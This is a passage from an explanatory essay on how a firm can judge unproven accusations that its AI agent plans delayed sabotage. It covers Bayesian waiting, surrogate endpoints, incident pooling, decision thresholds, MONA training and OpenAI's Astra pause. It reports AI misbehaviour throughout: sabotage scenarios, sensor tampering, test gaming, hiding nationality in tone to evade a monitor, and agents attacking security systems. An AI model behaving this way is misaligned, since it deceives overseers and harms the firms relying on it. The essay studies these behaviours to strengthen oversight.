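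A quiet period is also no evidence against an accusation if the harm had no chance to occur. Suppose the firm responds to accusation (c) by requiring a person to approve every release of the agent's package. The rule is a sensible precaution, but S(t) is close to 1 while it lasts, because a saboteur would wait for the firm to lift it. A year without harm under the rule is therefore not a good reason to drop it.

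If the watchdog says only that the agent will do harm "eventually", it can claim an average delay of ten years, and a year without harm then lowers the probability that the accusation is true only from 30% to 28%. An accuser who wants the evaluator to wait should therefore have to say, before the wait begins, how the risk is spread over time.

### Why a clean record cannot prove a very low risk

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the failure rate could be after a run of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability f, n trials will all succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with n trials without a failure at 95% confidence.

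If the agent has published 60 harmless releases of its package, the chance that any one release is harmful could still be as high as 5%. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless releases. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and alike, as when a machine makes the same part repeatedly, but a saboteur chooses which release to corrupt. Jia Tan's first two years of contributions to XZ Utils would have produced a reassuringly low figure, but it would have been very weak evidence that later contributions were safe.

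Engineers met a similar limit when they began to put software in control of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

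They asked what an engineer can conclude from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Starting with some confidence in the program may not help much. An engineer who tests for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the program will run that long.

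Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In test records from one command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

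If the firm's agent has a clean record of 12 months, the formula gives it a 46% chance of staying clean for another 14. That seems much too pessimistic, because having "no opinion" in this sense means assuming that every program will eventually fail and being unsure only when. The waiting formula, by contrast, allows a probability of 1 − p that no harm is coming.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a program may contain no relevant fault, such as good engineering practice and checks for bugs, from evidence that it fails only at some low rate. They think treating the two separately would help with systems that must run for a long time. An evaluator who reads a forty-line script and finds nothing wrong can therefore lower p itself by a great deal, while a year without visible harm only multiplies the odds by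 S(t).

By 2011, cheap computers had made it possible to run enormous numbers of tests on emulators, which imitate the real machine. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubt then concerns the testing equipment and whether it would recognise a failure. They also complain that other writers credit them with fixed numerical limits, when the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

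### Asking for a sign by month three

The evaluator can learn faster by watching for signs that should appear before the harm. When the watchdog makes accusation (c), the evaluator asks what should be visible by the end of month three if the accusation is true, and how likely that sign would be if the accusation were false. The watchdog might answer that the agent will make at least ten more services load its package, even though no task calls for it.

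Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens in 50% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the probability that the accusation is true rises from 7.4% to about 29%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50% divided by 90%, or 0.56, and the probability falls to about 4%.

With a constant risk and a mean delay of 24 months, the absence of the sign at three months is as informative as about 14 months without harm. Both have a likelihood ratio of 0.56, whereas three months without harm have a ratio of 0.88.

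The watchdog has to name the sign in advance, because a busy agent does many slightly odd things, and a watchdog searching three months of logs afterward can nearly always find one. If it could later call any of 20 events suspicious, and a harmless agent has a 5% chance of producing each one independently, at least one will occur 64% of the time. The evaluator should also get the second of the two percentages, how often harmless agents show the sign, from somebody other than the watchdog, since understating it makes any sign look stronger.

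Nobody should tell the accused agent what the sign is. Unlike a tumour, which doesn't respond to the choice of scan, an agent that knew the watchdog was counting services could avoid adding any for three months and prepare something else. Even an agent that hasn't been told might guess, so signs that a saboteur can't easily avoid are better. For example, an agent can postpone adding services, but it can't harm the billing service through a package unless the billing service loads that package.

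For accusation (a), there may be no early sign, because the backup job is finished and its author has nothing left to do. Early signs are most useful where the harm still requires preparation, as in (b) and (c), which are also the cases where inspection helps least.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have used early signs, called *surrogate endpoints*, for decades because trials that measure survival take years. They might measure whether a drug shrinks a tumour, for example, as a guide to whether it will prolong life. They need the early sign to estimate how much good or harm a treatment will do, which is harder than judging whether a sign makes an accusation somewhat more or less likely to be true.

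The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate in 1989. If W is the treatment, S the early measure and Y the long-term outcome, then:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once the early measure is known, knowing whether the patient had the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome. In practice, the treatment must affect the outcome only through what the early measure records. Tumour size fails this test if a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, because a patient who took the drug will then have different prospects from one who didn't, even if their tumours are the same size.

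A single measure rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. They take older records that contain the early measures and the long-term outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. These records need not show who received the treatment.
2. They run a new experiment and collect only the early measures.
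3. They use the formula to predict each participant's long-term outcome. The predicted value is the *surrogate index*.
4. They compare the average index of the people who received the treatment with that of the people who did not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial finds smaller school classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.3. The estimated long-term effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points, and researchers can calculate it before the pupils are old enough to finish school.

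The method needs three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be as good as random after researchers adjust for the participants' known characteristics. The early measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. And the early measures must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had assigned people to it at random and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey's team built their index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to estimate the Riverside figure from early data alone. The table compares the index with the naive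 method, which assumes that the effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true figure. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, which the index could account for using the older records.

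The success is less secure than it looks in the table. Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could check their own assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that Prentice's criterion failed. But comparability did fail, since people in Riverside ended up with employment about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. Without Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nearly all the precision comes from that criterion, which users of the method normally can't test because they don't yet have the treated people's long-term outcomes.

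Other tests have had similar results. *Estimating long term treatment effects* summarises a comparison across nine long-running trials in development economics. The surrogate index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked. But its margins of error were about half the size of those from the real long-term results. It was unclear whether a longer delay makes the bias worse.

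Technology firms use the method over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) looked back at 200 experiments at Netflix and compared decisions based on two weeks of data with decisions based on two months. Of the changes that the index would have led the firm to adopt, 79% also passed at two months, but the index identified only 65% of all the changes that passed at two months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners also use the term "surrogate index" for any short-term effect that they treat as a long-term one, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. This practice comes close to the naive method in the job-training test.

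An evaluator could build an index for accidental harm from a firm's own records, using the number of failed updates or unreviewed releases to predict outages a year later. The index would be much less useful against sabotage, because comparability requires that the same early behaviour has the same consequences in the old records and the new case. The old records come almost entirely from agents with nothing to hide, and a competent saboteur would behave like one of them until it acted.

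### When the sign improves and the outcome gets worse

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s revealed the best-known failure of a surrogate. People with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs reduce the irregular beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives and were already prescribing them widely.

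The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats had decreased on one of the drugs, so the early sign had improved in all of them. The researchers then gave some patients the drug and others a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, a death rate more than twice as high.

The most likely explanation is that the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which did not show up in the counts of extra beats. Suppressing the irregular beats did not prevent death, even though the beats predicted it. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. If unused permissions are the early sign and the agent gives up half of them after the accusation, the evaluator may be relieved. The agent may have become less dangerous, or it may have found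 that it can do everything it needs through the package.

A hidden common cause can mislead in the same way, even when the early measure captures every route by which the action works. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of an online service trying to keep its users. An unrecorded factor, such as how much people like the service to begin with, may make them both use it more now and stay longer. Old data will then exaggerate how much current use affects whether they stay. A change to the service could therefore raise use in the short term but drive people away in the long term, a reversal statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

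Cancer medicine provides figures on how often a promising early sign leads to the hoped-for result. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some drugs onto the market because of such a sign, called a surrogate, if the manufacturer later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. This route is called accelerated approval. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 such approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a drug. By November 2024, 27 had evidence that patients lived longer, 30 had evidence that they did not, and for the other 33 it was still unknown.

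Counting only the 57 with an answer, the early sign led to longer life 47% of the time. Other studies used different samples and different definitions of benefit:

- AACR (2024), the American Association for Cancer Research, reports a study of 46 drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.
- According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, an earlier study covered all cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012, of which 67% rested on a surrogate. After about four and a half years, 86% of these had shown no survival gain or had an unknown effect on survival.

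We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for tumour shrinkage from these figures alone, because we would also need to know how often drugs that fail to shrink tumours prolong life, and few such drugs reach a large trial. Patients can also benefit without living longer. Acting on the early sign also did some good. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, although three of the 90 approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of that.

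The FDA later converted 51 of the 90 approvals to regular ones, and 26 of those conversions again relied on surrogates. An evaluator can likewise end up confirming one early sign with another. If the agent's unused permissions and spare cloud credit both seem to support the accusation, the evaluator has checked twice what the agent holds but still knows nothing about what it will do.

The time that confirmation takes is itself evidence. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024 and found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. It advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning. The waiting formula leads to the same conclusion. If good drugs are usually confirmed within three years, a drug still unconfirmed after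 six has become less likely to be good. A watchdog that postpones its predicted sign from month three to month six, and then to month nine, should lose credibility each time.

### Pooling what many firms see

A single firm may wait years for a sign that another firm has already seen. Hospitals and airlines deal with this through *adverse-event reporting*, in which manufacturers and users report harm to a central body. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar arrangement for AI. It points out that many risks become apparent only once people use an AI system, and that regulators struggle to tell speculative dangers from substantiated ones without a standard way to record what happens.

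Pooling observations across firms could greatly shorten the wait. Suppose 100 firms run the same agent, whose underlying model is accused of being a saboteur with a constant risk of acting and a mean delay of 24 months. If the copies act independently, the first harm should appear at one of the firms within about a week. One quiet month across all 100 firms would lower the probability that the accusation is true from 30% to under 1%, whereas 24 quiet months at a single firm would lower it only to 14%.

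That calculation assumes that every firm would notice the harm, connect it with the agent and report it. If firms report only one harm in ten, the quiet month lowers the probability only to 22%. Reporting systems of this kind are passive, meaning that the central body waits for reports to arrive, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many firms use the agent and how diligently they look for harm. Pooling doesn't help if every copy of the agent has the same trigger date, because none of them will cause the harm before then.

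For dormant changes, the most valuable report would come before any harm. If one firm finds a scheduled job that will disable its backups in December 2027, 99 others can search for the same lines that afternoon. Gailmard and colleagues note that reporting systems in other fields cover near misses as well as actual harm. But they recommend making reports mandatory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest, because broad or vague duties may discourage participation or produce many poor reports. A dormant job that has hurt nobody would probably fall into the voluntary group, and a firm may be reluctant to announce that its own agent tried to sabotage it. An explicit rule that a disabled trigger counts as a severe event would make these reports mandatory, and it would add little work because such discoveries should be rare.

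The reports would also help with accusations that don't involve a shared model. Over several years, they could show how often agents that gather unneeded access go on to do harm. Every calculation so far has used an invented figure for this rate.

### Who should judge the outcome?

After the wait, somebody has to judge whether the outcome was good or bad. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that judgment.

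The case for hindsight is that outcomes correct mistakes that no amount of thought would have revealed. For example, an evaluator in 2026 may be sure that staff test the backups every quarter, until a failed restoration in 2028 shows that they never did. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on simulated outcomes also protected raters from a persuasive chatbot.

The case against starts from the fact that an action can affect the evidence people later use to judge it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It considers many plans, predicts what the security camera will show after each one, and carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but footage that looks just as good can come from plans that replace the diamond with a fake or interfere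 with the camera.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might fool every camera, and they think people should avoid having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather train the AI's prediction model to report the information it has, including whether the camera footage is accurate. But people can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The answers differ only when a person would be fooled, and those are the cases where people need an accurate report.

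The action can also change the judges. The usual example is an advertisement that leaves everyone who sees it obsessed with paperclips. People who consider the advertisement beforehand will reject it because they don't want to become like that, but after seeing it they will approve because they now love paperclips. If developers reward an AI for outcomes that people approve of in hindsight, they reward it for changing people in ways that produce approval, even if every sensor works correctly.

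Judging in advance may not avoid the problem. If evaluators today look at a detailed prediction of 2040 and find the technology and customs too strange to assess, they might instead ask whether the people in it seem happy, or read the reports those people will write. They would then be leaving the decision to people whom the action may have influenced.

Milder versions of this happen in offices. By 2028, the firm's agent may have written two years of incident summaries, trained the new administrators and built the dashboard that shows whether the backups work. If the firm then asks its staff whether giving the agent so much access was a good idea, they may well sincerely say yes, based on what the agent has shown them.

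The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of judgment. The outcome is by far the best guide to questions of fact, such as whether the billing service went down for an hour, provided the record comes from a source the agent doesn't control. The agent's influence is a real danger when the question is what people want, as it is when they judge whether the firm is better off for depending on the agent. The scheme in the diamond story already separates the two kinds, since a model learns from experience what actions lead to and people judge the predicted results before the AI acts. An evaluator can separate them with the resolution rule in a forecasting question, which lets events in 2028 determine only whether the harm has occurred.

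This becomes harder as the delay grows, because nobody can write a sensible definition of harm for a world they don't understand. Christiano proposes deferring in short steps. People in 2029 would judge whether 2030 looks good, after people in 2028 had judged that 2029 was going well, and so on back to the present. Each group would judge a world only one year away, before living through it, so the method doesn't rely on people today to judge 2030 directly or on people in 2030 to judge their own world.

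He also doesn't expect evaluators to detect every subtle attempt at manipulation. They would decide in advance which influences they want to be exposed to, such as conversations with friends or a particular kind of advice, and shut out the rest. He thinks these judgments need not be especially hard, because they resemble ordinary decisions about what to do tomorrow. He admits that the process is a bit scary but thinks it is not really worse than the present, when everyone uses their own faculties to plan the next year.

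The comparison with ordinary life is fair, but ordinary life doesn't usually include a capable system that gains from steering the process. Small errors can also build up along the chain. If each year's evaluators have a 95% chance of passing sound judgment on to their successors, the chance that judgment is still sound is 90% after two years and 36% after twenty. Gradual changes are the hardest to catch, since each group compares its successors only with itself. Choosing good influences is difficult even without AI, because people compete to shape one another's opinions, and that competition is hard to separate from the discussion that helps people think.

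The harms alleged in all three accusations against the firm's agent would appear within about two years, so the chain of panels needs only one or two handovers. Before each one, the current panel can check who will choose the next panel's members, who will pay them and where their logs will come from. If the logs will come from the agent's own dashboard, the current panel should arrange another source before it hands over.

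## Deciding while the accusation is unresolved

The evaluator may inspect the change, simulate the future, ask forecasters and watch for months, and still have only a probability that the accusation is true. The firm has to decide anyway, because leaving the agent's change in place is also a decision.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let C_B be the cost of acting on a false accusation, and so blocking something harmless, and let C_H be the cost of ignoring a true one. If the accusation has probability p of being true, then on average:

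- acting costs (1 − p) × C_B;
- ignoring costs p × C_H.

Acting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is below the second, which rearranges to:

p > C_B / (C_B + C_H)

Suppose the harm is $1 million. If acting on a false accusation costs $20,000, the firm should act whenever the probability is above about 2%. If it costs $200,000, the threshold is about 17%. In the running example, the probability was 7.4% after the watchdog's flag and 30% after a positive test.

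| Probability | Average cost of ignoring | Average cost of the $20,000 step | Average cost of the $200,000 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | $74,000 | $19,000 | $185,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The flag alone therefore justifies the cheap step but not the expensive one. After the positive test, either is better than doing nothing.

C_H must be the average loss when an accusation is true, which may be much smaller than the worst loss. The backup job had an 18% chance of leading to lost data, so an average harm of $1 million would mean the data was worth about $5.5 million. The firm should also subtract from C_H any costs it would pay whether or not it acted. If the expensive step costs $200,000 even when the accusation is true, acting on a true accusation saves only $800,000, and the threshold rises from 17% to 20%.

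When the threshold is low, further checking can waste money. In the running example, a negative test result would lower the probability from 7.4% to about 1.9%, just under the cheap step's threshold. The firm would take the cheap step after a positive result and be almost indifferent after a negative one, so running the test first would save it only about $850 on average. If the $200,000 step were the only one available, the same test would be worth about $32,000, because a positive result would change the firm's decision.

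The watchdog's error rates also matter less for a cheap step. Under the plausible error rates considered earlier, the chance that a flag is right ranges from 3.9% to 29%. That whole range is above the cheap step's threshold of 2%, but the expensive step's threshold of 17% falls within it.

### Responses between allowing and forbidding

The firm usually has several choices besides approving the agent's change and banning it:

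| Response | Example | Cost if the agent is honest | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the change | Delete the backup job and keep a copy of the script | The firm loses whatever the change was for | The agent may try again in another way |
| Hold it | Stop the agent from publishing new releases until a set date | Delay | The harm may come after the hold ends |
| Limit its scope | Let only the 15 services that need the package load it | Some lost benefit | Damage to those 15 services |
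| Allow it, with agreed early signs and a review date | Leave the cloud credit in place and check again in three months | The work of watching | Harm before the review, or without any sign |

Undoing the change is the obvious response to accusation (a), since deleting or restoring a scheduled job takes only a minute. The agent's extra access rights are nearly as easy to remove and restore. The package is harder to remove because 60 services already depend on it.

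Taking a cheap step weakens the case for an expensive one. Suppose that for $20,000 the firm can lock the version of the package that each service loads and have a person approve every new release, and that this prevents 80% of the harm. Replacing the package would prevent the other 20%, for another $180,000. That extra spending protects only $200,000, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the accusation is true exceeds 180,000 / (180,000 + 200,000), or 47%. If the probability is 30%, the firm should keep the package with these restrictions, even though replacing it would have been worthwhile if that were the only option.

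A hold needs an end date and a rule for what happens if nobody has settled the matter by then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own research. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

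That default suits a break-in that may already be under way, but it would be a bad one for most accusations of delayed harm. Nobody can prove in 30 minutes that an agent will behave well until 2028, so the firm would pause nearly everything the watchdog flagged. A more reasonable rule might replace the pause with a limit on the agent's scope after four weeks, unless the watchdog has produced new evidence.

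### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when the area's future value is uncertain. Development is hard to reverse, while preserving the area lets people decide later, when they may know more about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference counts in favour of preservation, even for someone who cares only about average results.

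The same reasoning applies if the agent proposes to move the firm's other 140 services onto its package and retire the code they use now. Suppose the firm could not reverse the move in time to prevent harm, and would gain $100,000 if the accusation is false but lose $1 million if it is true. With a 7.4% chance that the accusation is true, going ahead gains about $18,000 on average, so the firm should agree if it had to choose today.

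But the firm could wait three months for the early sign described above, which appears in 50% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. Suppose waiting reduces the gain from a harmless move to $90,000. If the firm refuses when the sign appears and goes ahead when it doesn't, it gains about $38,000 on average, more than twice as much as before. Waiting would remain the better choice as long as the delay cost less than about $34,000.

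This benefit comes entirely from what the firm learns, so if no new evidence can arrive in those three months, the delay only costs money. The sign must also be able to appear during the hold, so the firm postpones the large move but still lets the agent add services on its own.

Delay can also be the most expensive choice. Suppose the flagged change is a security patch, and each week without it carries a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost $1 million. A four-week hold then costs about $78,000 on average. Ignoring the accusation costs $74,000, so the hold is a mistake even if it would certainly prevent the harm the watchdog predicts.

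A seeded dependency becomes harder to remove the longer the firm waits. If replacing the package costs $200,000 with 60 services and the number of services doubles next quarter, replacement will cost about $400,000, and the probability of the accusation being true needed to justify it will rise from 17% to 29%. By then, the evaluator may be more confident that the accusation is true but still find replacement too expensive. Stopping new services from adopting the package prevents this increase and costs very little if the accusation is false.

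### When cheap holds add up

The watchdog in the running example raises 1,075 flags for every 20,000 actions, and 995 of them are false. Each hold costs $20,000, so holds on the false flags cost $19.9 million. The firm would still come out ahead if each of the 80 true flags prevented a separate loss of $1 million. But the threshold formula treats each accusation as if it were the only one, and the firm can lose the same data only once. If all 80 true flags concern a single $1 million loss, the holds cost about 20 times what they could save. They would be worthwhile only if each cost about $1,000 or less. At $20,000 each, the firm should restrict the agent once instead of holding its actions one at a time.

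Holds also delay one another. If the agent takes 20,000 actions a month, about 49 flags arrive each working day. If the evaluators can clear 40 of them, the backlog grows by nine a day. After three months, a new flag waits about three weeks for review, although the firm approved the hold as a one-day delay.

False alarms affect long tasks most, because each extra step could trigger one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on one of the company's models, warns users that monitoring may pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In some products users can review the action and continue, but in others the task stops.

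If every flag triggers a hold, the watchdog can block anything it objects to without convincing anyone. The firm could limit it to, say, 100 holds a month, so that it has to choose its strongest accusations. But an agent with something to hide could provoke 100 false alarms and then act, so the firm could exempt from the limit any accusation that an evaluator can check in minutes, such as one that names a script and a date.

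### Refusing plans that nobody can judge beforehand

The firm could adopt a general rule instead of judging accusations one at a time. Under this rule, the agent could take an action only if a reviewer can see beforehand why it would be useful in the long run. The reviewer then wouldn't have to predict whether the agent will do harm. The rule would exclude the job in accusation (a), because nobody could explain why the firm would want its backups disabled in 14 months. It would also exclude an unused right to create accounts, unless the agent gave a good reason for having it. It might well permit the package in (c), since sharing code between services is normally sensible.

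Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a similar rule into the training of AI agents. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and it gives each step credit for the rewards that follow. If r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next one and so on, training adjusts the present step to maximise:

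r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. An early step can therefore become a habit because it makes later rewards easier to get, even if nobody would have approved of it. MONA removes all the later terms and adds one new one:

r₁ + a₁

The new term, a₁, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. An agent can still learn long plans, but training reinforces each step only as far as the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Training would not reward the agent for gathering access for later use unless the overseer saw a point in it at the time.

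Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three tasks in which an agent could use an early step to set up cheating later. In a programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer was told to check whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

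In a second task, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training did better than is possible without using nationality, yet it almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh applicants with the same finances. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

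The third task was a small grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would see the box and end the game. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes for extra points. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the results from the original team's published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

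The overseer in that game was unrealistically good, because its approval came from a perfect solution the researchers had computed in advance. Heath replaced it with a simple overseer that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still didn't cheat, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's results come mostly from single runs with very little training, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Still, the results suggest that MONA depends heavily on a competent overseer.

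MONA also stopped preventing cheating when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. Training on simulated outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping chatbot, may carry the same risk. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help against a single flattering or misleading answer, but think it may reward an agent for arranging a good-looking outcome over several steps. A firm can probably still use a simulation to judge an accusation, provided it doesn't then train the agent on the simulated results.

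Under such a rule, the firm loses every good plan its reviewers fail to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. It would have been difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn.

They reply that people can recognise many good plans they couldn't have invented. The agent may explain its reasoning, and the overseer may commission forecasts or research before approving a step. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that he often sees excellent research proposals he would never have come up with himself. Filan thought a top player might even have approved AlphaGo's move, since commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He added that some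 openings Go programs have discovered make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, argue that losing some good plans is probably a worthwhile trade for systems far more capable than people. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did great harm. The experiments don't show how much useful work developers would lose by using MONA, because the rewards were flawed on purpose and the MONA agents therefore did the real tasks better.

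Filan also noted that an overseer following the rule might approve a harmful plan, because they could correctly predict its good result without noticing the bad means used to achieve it. For example, a company structure might make money only because of something shady. Lindner thought this unlikely when a person thinks the plan through, but agreed that it could happen if the overseer relied on a prediction market, because some traders might understand the trick and bet on its success. The firm's reviewers should therefore be able to explain how an action will help, and should reject any action supported only by a favourable forecast. Even then, MONA only stops training from rewarding hidden preparation, so an agent that acquired a harmful aim in some other way could still pursue it.

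### OpenAI's pause on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a danger it had not yet confirmed. It was unsure what Astra, an unreleased model, could do, but nobody had accused Astra of doing anything. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

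OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that, based on early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, until it met them. Other work continued under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the pause may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

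Acting on a danger merely because it can't be ruled out implies a very low threshold for action. That makes sense if the possible harm is far greater than the losses from delay, but OpenAI's announcements include no estimate of the probability of harm, its size, or the losses from delay, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to meet them. Monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Only part of this expense came from the doubts about Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI links a separate two-week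 pause in some of its training to that incident.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. During one evaluation, the model had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. The company had already restarted its large training run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. It planned to release Astra soon and limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

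OpenAI could settle the question in under four weeks because a capability already exists and testers can ask a model to demonstrate it. Whether Astra would ever attack a system without permission is closer to accusation (b), which is about what the firm's agent will do with its access. OpenAI tested this by giving models extremely hard tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems open to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI still planned to release Astra with monitoring that can stop its work.
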